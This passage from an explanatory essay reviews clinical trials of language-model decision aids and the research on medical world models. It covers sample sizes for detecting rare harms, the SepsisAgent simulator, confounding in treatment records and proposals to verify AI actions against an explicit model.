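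Laboratory tests provided an objective check. Of 449 patients with a usable result for anaemia, 49 had it. The health workers' original plans included an anaemia test for four of the 49, and the revised plans included one for five. The revisions added 27 anaemia tests overall and found one more case. The physicians also ordered the test for only four of the 49, so the symptoms may have been a poor guide to who had anaemia.

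These results should make us more cautious about the improvements in both Kenyan studies, because reviewers there also worked from notes. But the Nigerian study involved different staff, different clinics and a differently designed tool, so it doesn't show that the Kenyan improvements were illusory.

### Which failures a world model could repair

In the gravest case in the first Kenyan study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red warnings recommending oxygen and a further check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the warnings, because they did not display reliably in the first weeks. A better model of the body would not have helped, since the advice was right but was either not displayed or not acted on. The same is true of most of the unresolved warnings, although clinicians might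 take the tool's warnings more seriously if it gave fewer false alarms.

Another safety report concerned a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, for which the tool's model had failed to suggest an alternative. Checking a list of such drugs against a record of the pregnancy would have caught the error without any representation of how the drug harms the fetus.

A world model is more likely to help with the incomplete messages in the British study. A doctor asks someone with a headache about a stiff neck because the answer helps to separate meningitis from migraine. A system that represents how diseases produce symptoms could choose its questions in the same way, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the pregnant woman who might have had pre-eclampsia. Better questions could recover some of the 26 points lost before a relevant condition came up. They would do less for the other 34, which depend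 on whether the user recognises the right suggestion. A single clear instruction might help more with those than a list of possible diseases.

Missing information explains less of the Nigerian result. Abaluck and colleagues found that the model made nearly four suggestions per patient. About half would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and a third would have taken it further away. When the researchers replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's own observations, the suggestions about laboratory tests improved somewhat. But the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan. A better model of disease might reduce that number. Some of those suggestions may be reasonable disagreements, since the comparison treats the physician as correct.

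Errors about urgency are the ones a world model is most likely to fix. In the British scenarios, the models chose the wrong response 44 per cent of the time even when given all the facts, and ChatGPT Health underestimated emergencies. To decide whether a patient can wait until tomorrow, a system has to predict what will probably happen overnight without treatment. A transition model makes this kind of prediction, with "wait" as the action. Better training on rare emergencies or a rule that favours caution could also reduce these errors, but nobody has compared those remedies with a world model on the same cases.

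### Rare harms

Reviewers in the second Kenyan trial attributed no death or hospital admission to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this is not evidence of equal safety, because the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. If the tool fatally misled a clinician once in every 10,000 visits, the chance of at least one such death among the 4,693 patients in the tool group would have been only 37 per cent.

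One death would prove little unless someone could trace it to the tool. To detect the harm by comparing two equal groups, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the rate of harm without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For one extra harm per 10,000 patients, the answer depends on how common the same outcome is without the tool:

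| Rate of the outcome without the tool | Patients in each group | Patients in total |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 78,000 | 157,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 470,000 |
| 37 in 10,000 (all deaths and hospital admissions in the Kenyan control group) | 5.8 million | 11.6 million |

The first row applies only if reviewers can recognise a type of harm that never happens without the model. The last row applies if they can only count deaths and admissions. A trial that randomises clinicians instead of patients needs more patients, because those who share a clinician tend to have similar results. The Kenyan researchers assumed this would increase the number needed by half. On that assumption, even the first row requires about 235,000 patients, about 24 times as many as they enrolled.

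A hospital network could learn more from fewer cases by investigating every serious event individually, as Penda did. That is how the researchers found out about the infant and the unseen warnings. The method works poorly for harms that look like the ordinary course of a disease, such as a cancer that the tool gave no reason to suspect.

### Unsupervised use and newer models

A clinician made every decision in both Kenyan studies, and in Nigeria no patient received treatment on the model's advice. The trials therefore measured a language model together with the people who could overrule it. If a system acted alone, no clinician would reject the 4 per cent of red-warning advice that reviewers considered unsafe or inappropriate, but none would ignore the good advice either. These studies can't predict whether the net effect would help or harm patients. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI system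 in Utah is already prescribing medicine to patients.

All the clinical results with a named model come from GPT-4o or o1. Newer models have long since surpassed both and would probably give better advice. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether that would help the public, because their participants did not benefit from advice that was already much better than their own judgment.

Larger trials would make this problem worse. Enrolling 235,000 patients at the second Kenyan trial's recruitment rate would take more than five years, and the developer would replace the model several times before the trial ended. Findings about displays, coaching and how people describe their symptoms should apply fairly well to a new model, but a hospital that switches models has to estimate the new model's rate of fatal mistakes from scratch.

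## Separate world models for medicine

Researchers have begun to build the separate world models that the systems in those clinical studies lacked. At least one company expects these models to lead to AI that can safely act on its own in a clinic. A medical world model is a network that learns from patient records or scans how a patient's state changes over time. Ideally, it learns how that state would change under each treatment a doctor might choose.

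### From a record to a predicted course

Suppose a patient in intensive care has sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Her blood pressure is falling. Doctors can give her intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little treatment deprives her organs of blood, and too much fluid can build up in her lungs.

As Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Medical world models in healthcare*, a world model first uses an encoder to turn her measurements, notes and scans into a list of numbers, the state s₀. A second network takes this state and a possible treatment a₀ and predicts her next state, perhaps four hours later. The software then feeds the predicted state back in with the next planned treatment, and so on. The probability of a whole course is

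p(s₁ … sₙ | s₀, a₀ … aₙ₋₁) = p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × p(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

Repeating this for other plans, such as more fluid and less vasopressor, gives several predicted courses to compare.

The formula has the same structure as the one for a language model's answer, with patient states in place of tokens. The main difference is that treatments are a separate input. Some models of health records instead combine treatments and outcomes in one sequence, the patient's history, and continue it as a language model continues a text. They may forecast well, but they predict doctors' decisions as well as the course of the disease.

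Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub (2025), in *Beyond Generative AI*, rank medical world models by what they can do. The simplest predict how a patient will change under usual care. Others predict the result of a specified treatment, compare treatments the patient did not receive, or plan and carry out a sequence of actions. Most of the systems they reviewed did only the first or second of these.

Three older kinds of system also make predictions about patients:

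| System | What it offers for the patient with sepsis | Where its rules come from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | One number, such as her chance of dying within 90 days | Past records |
| Mechanistic simulator | Her blood pressure over time under each treatment | Equations for the heart and blood vessels |
| Digital twin | A virtual copy of her that each new measurement updates | Equations, past records or both |
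| Medical world model | Her predicted state every few hours under each treatment | Mainly past records |

The categories overlap. A digital twin can use a world model to make its predictions, and developers can build known equations into a world model.

### Predicting representations instead of raw data

LeCun favours the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. It might be useful for ultrasound videos of the heart, which are full of unpredictable speckle that doctors don't need. A model that has to predict every pixel wastes computation on the speckle, whereas JEPA predicts a compressed representation of the next images.

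It has one encoder, E₁, for what the model has already seen, and another, E₂, for what comes next. A predictor f tries to get from the first representation to the second, and training reduces the distance between its guess and the real one:

‖ f(E₁(x), a) − E₂(y) ‖²

Here x is the video so far, y is what follows, and a is any further information, such as how the operator moved the probe. The encoders could make prediction perfect but useless by turning every video into the same numbers. Developers prevent this by putting extra conditions on the representations or by letting E₂ change only slowly.

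The encoders can discard whatever is hard to predict. This helps them filter out speckle, but they may also discard a rare clinical sign, because ignoring a sign that appears in one patient in a thousand hardly changes the average training error.

The results for medical records are mixed. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Divergence of Accuracy and Mechanism Consistency*, compared designs on eight datasets, four of them clinical. JEPA predicted worse than models that worked directly with the measurements. A different compressed representation, trained beforehand and then frozen, reduced the average error by 9.9 per cent. But none of these datasets tracked more than six measurements of the system's state, so JEPA had little irrelevant detail to discard. Fan and colleagues cite a more favourable result for Clin-JEPA, a model of hourly intensive-care records. Its predictions deteriorated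 less over 48-hour simulations than those of designs that trained the encoder and predictor separately.

### AMI Labs and Nabla

The best-known commercial plan for medical world models comes from AMI Labs and Nabla, a company whose software writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. In December 2025 they announced an exclusive partnership that gives Nabla first access to AMI's world models. In *Nabla Announces Exclusive Partnership With Advanced Machine Intelligence*, Nabla (2025) says that world models will enable "deterministic, auditable decision-making" and that it aims to be first to bring "FDA-certifiable" AI agents to healthcare. The FDA regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States.

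AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. In *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models*, Groll, Raison and Lebrun (2026) repeat the claims about determinism and regulation, still as predictions. Their announcement names no medical product that uses a world model and reports no test of one. Nabla's existing product, which hundreds of health organisations use, helps with documentation.

The people making these claims have a financial interest in them. LeCun founded AMI and was a founding investor in Nabla. Alex LeBrun, Nabla's co-founder, stepped down as its chief executive to run AMI but remained Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist.

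Determinism would add less to reliability than the announcements suggest. A deterministic system always gives the same answer to the same input, which makes errors easier to reproduce and investigate. But it can give the same wrong answer every time, as the very consistent Llama model in the HIV study often seemed to do. Developers can also make a language model nearly deterministic by having it always choose the most probable token. A patient's response to a drug is uncertain, so a good world model should give probabilities for several outcomes, even if the software always calculates the same probabilities.

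The regulator certifies particular products for particular uses, not whole types of AI. An encouraging precedent comes from diabetes, where Fan and colleagues report that the regulator accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, as a substitute for animal trials of automatic insulin control. But the simulator is mechanistic, its developers had validated it extensively against clinical data, and the regulator accepted it only for this narrow purpose.

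### What researchers have tested

Fan and colleagues searched four databases in July 2026 and screened 1,455 distinct records. Only 14 studies met their strict definition of a medical world model, and more than half of those were preprints. They conclude that forecasting a patient's course and comparing treatments are technically feasible, but that the evidence is too weak to establish any clinical benefit. They relied partly on software for the screening, so they may have missed some studies.

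Some of the most convincing tests the review describes come from ultrasound. One system guided operators in moving a probe to obtain a standard view of the carotid artery in the neck. It succeeded in 86 per cent of simulated sessions on old recordings and in 83 per cent of attempts on new volunteers. Developers and operators get far more feedback here than in prescribing, because a wrong movement shows up on the screen within seconds and does no harm.

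### A language model with a patient simulator

SepsisAgent is the most direct test of whether a separate world model helps a language model prescribe. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*. They built a simulator from 20,092 intensive-care stays at one American hospital. It represents a patient with 42 variables and predicts the patient's condition over the next four hours under any of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose.

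They first gave the simulator to three existing language models. Its effect on one dangerous error, a high dose of vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high, was disappointing:

| Share of decisions with this error | Alone | With simulator | With simulator and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.18% | 2.87% | 1.60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.58% | 2.60% | 1.16% |
| o3 | 1.57% | 1.72% | 0.24% |

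Access to the simulator alone made the error slightly more common in all three models. According to Wu and colleagues, the models prioritized the quickest predicted improvement in blood pressure and neglected later risks. Adding a short text summary of the treatment guidelines reduced the error in all three.

The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to use the simulator, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning on simulated patients. The trained model, SepsisAgent, made the overdosing error in 0.14 per cent of decisions, compared with 0.19 per cent for the hospital's doctors. Over 725 patients with about 12 decisions each, the difference is roughly four decisions. In a separate check of 241 patients, emergency specialists confirmed overdosing failures in 0.8 per cent with SepsisAgent and in 7.1 to 10.3 per cent with the three models that had the simulator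 but not this training.

It is much harder to say whether patients would have done better, because nobody treated them on SepsisAgent's advice. The researchers estimated this from the records by giving more weight to patients whose doctors chose what SepsisAgent would have chosen, but few doctors' choices match SepsisAgent's for long. For example, if SepsisAgent made the doctor's exact choice 70 per cent of the time, the two would agree on all 12 decisions for only 1.4 per cent of patients, or about 10 of the 725.

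SepsisAgent came first on two of three such estimates and second on the other, and it scored about twice as high as the doctors on all three. These estimates are questionable because GPT-4.1-mini on its own also scored as well as or better than the doctors, even though it overdosed patients more than ten times as often. The doctors may also have responded to things they saw at the bedside that are not among the 42 variables. A further test used 2,862 stays from an earlier collection of records, but from the same hospital.

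The simulator makes some impossible predictions. In an example from Wu and colleagues, SepsisAgent considers three volumes of fluid for a 76-year-old man with a platelet count of 151. The simulator predicts that four hours later his count will be 59 with a low volume, 220 with a medium volume and 181 with a very high one. Fluid could hardly cause that pattern. SepsisAgent chooses the very high volume, citing the good predictions for blood pressure and lactate. The simulator then returns a level of −10.7 for a liver enzyme, which can't be negative. A range check would catch the negative enzyme level but not the platelet counts, each of which is possible on its own.

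One result does suggest that practice with a world model can improve a language model's own knowledge. When tested without the simulator, SepsisAgent was better than the original Qwen model at predicting which patients would need vasopressors within 24 hours. Given one patient who would and one who wouldn't, it ranked them correctly about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for Qwen. Part of the gain probably came from an earlier stage of training, which included this same prediction task.

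### A language model as the world model

A hospital might not need a separate simulator if a language model can predict what will happen to patients. Willems, Butterworth and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Future Querying* by asking language models questions such as whether a patient will recover within a week.

In one study, researchers took the notes of 9,733 intensive-care patients and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write questions and answers from individual reports. For each question, they chose an earlier point in time, hid everything after it, and had models predict the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged whether the predictions matched the hidden answers. The best models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, were right slightly more than half the time.

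That figure is hard to interpret because much of a patient's future is unpredictable, and the researchers did not measure how well doctors would do with the same notes. A model could also do fairly well by knowing what usually happens in intensive care, without following the particular patient. Further training on such questions raised the scores of three small models by 11.7 to 21.5 percentage points, to between 43 and 46 per cent, but some of the gain may come from practice with the style of the questions.

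Willems and colleagues regard accurate answers as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a world model. They leave questions about alternative treatments for later work, so their results concern only forecasting under the care patients actually received. The results show that a language model can do some of this forecasting from ordinary notes, but not that it could choose between two drugs.

### Learning the wrong effect from treatment records

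Choosing between drugs requires a causal model, and a separate world model trained on hospital records faces the same confounding as any other learner. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took forecasting models, changed one planned action and checked whether the forecast moved in the direction known to be right. For example, a higher dose of vasopressor should raise the predicted blood pressure. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

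The most accurate forecasting design scored no better than chance on four of the five datasets that allowed this test. Doctors raise the dose when blood pressure is falling, so a model can predict the pressure accurately under their decisions and still get the drug's effect backwards. Someone who chose a world model by its forecasting accuracy could easily pick one that produces dangerous advice.

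Zhang and colleagues largely fixed this by penalising models during training whenever a forecast moved the wrong way. Scores on the penalised relationships rose above 0.99 without any loss of accuracy. Fan and colleagues report similar success with an intensive-care model that had 70 rules about the direction in which 28 drugs act. It made the smallest errors in five tests under changed conditions, and reversing the rules made it worse.

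These remedies work, but people have to know the direction of each effect beforehand, and the direction isn't enough to determine the size. The rules also come from pharmacology, which textbooks cover. So the world models became more reliable by using written knowledge that a language model may already have, which is some evidence against the view that text is the weak part of the system.

Even when a model predicts the correct direction of a treatment's effect, the prediction can be hard to test because treatments are often given together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention Granularity Matters*, examined 945,707 hours of intensive care and found groups of settings, such as those of a dialysis machine, that always appeared together. Changing only one of them in a world model creates a combination that never occurred in its data. The model they tested may then underestimate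 how much the treatment matters.

Even perfect predictions of each treatment's risks would not show how many patients a drug harms, for the same reason that a trial cannot. In *Same Predictions, Different Harms*, Qi and Xiong (2026) prove that patient world models can make the same predictions about every transition and each treatment's risk, yet imply different shares of patients whom switching treatments would harm. In one of their examples, the predictions are consistent with any share from zero to a third. Knowing the patients' state partway through treatment lowered the upper limit from a half to a third, but this advantage shrinks under weaker assumptions about the two stages of care.

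### Long simulations and rare patients

LeCun's argument that small errors accumulate over a long answer applies to world models too, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Suppose every step adds an error of size ε and multiplies the existing error by g. After n steps the total is

ε × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

Over 12 four-hour steps, the total error is 4.7ε when g is 0.8 and 39.6ε when g is 1.2. A fairly stable patient may resemble the first case, because the body tends to correct small disturbances. In a patient close to collapse, small differences can grow. Long simulations are therefore probably least accurate for the patients who most need a good decision.

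Hospitals can limit the error that builds up in a simulation by measuring the patient again every few hours and restarting from the new state. That works for blood pressure, but it doesn't help with an irreversible decision such as an operation, where the doctor needs a long-range prediction before acting.

Records also cover few of the possible treatment sequences. Choosing among 25 options twelve times gives about 60 quadrillion sequences, while SepsisAgent's simulator was trained and tested on a total of about 20,000 stays. Doctors would never consider most of these sequences, but planning software might evaluate them, and it will tend to favour options whose outcomes the model overestimates. Suppose 25 treatments are equally good, and the predicted survival rate for each is off by a random amount, typically 5 percentage points. The highest prediction will then be nearly 10 points too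 high on average.

Planners can avoid options that are rare in the data, or stop for a doctor's input when the model is uncertain. This requires a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty, but Fan and colleagues cite a study in which a common measure failed. When the researchers hid half of the time points from a patient forecasting model, its errors rose sharply while its measured uncertainty fell.

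### Checking actions against an explicit model

A separate world model is useful even if it doesn't improve predictions, because other people can inspect and test it. A hospital that replaces its language model can also keep the world model, along with what the hospital has learned about the world model's errors.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues took this idea much further in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose combining a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, with a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The AI system that proposes the actions can be a black box, because its proposals are accepted only after they pass verification.

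For a prescription, the specification might be that the chance of a fatal potassium level within a day stays below one in 10,000. But a proof of this would be about the simulated patient. If the model is wrong about a real patient, the proof gives no protection, so

chance of harm ≤ 1/10,000 + chance that the model is wrong about this patient

If the model is seriously wrong about one patient in 100, the guarantee allows harm to as many as 101 patients in 10,000, nearly all of them because of the second term. Fan and colleagues make the same point about planning with learned models, where a safety guarantee is only as reliable as the model's calibration in the situations the planner explores.

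No existing model of a whole patient is close to accurate enough for this. Given one patient who died within 90 days and one who survived, SepsisAgent's simulator assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 80 per cent of the time.

If the model allows for every physiologically possible response, it will be right about almost everyone, so a defender of the proposal can argue that it only has to be cautious, not precise. But nearly every useful drug could then fail the check, because some patient might react badly to it, and leaving a patient with sepsis untreated is dangerous too.

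The approach is more promising for parts of medicine that a small model covers well. Software can prove that a prescription contains no drug on a patient's allergy list, or that an insulin pump never exceeds a set dose, without modelling the rest of the body. But the approach does not combine easily with JEPA, because a verifier needs a specification in terms such as potassium and blood pressure, while JEPA learns representations that need not correspond to anything a doctor can name. Developers would have to add another network to translate between the two, and that network could also be wrong.
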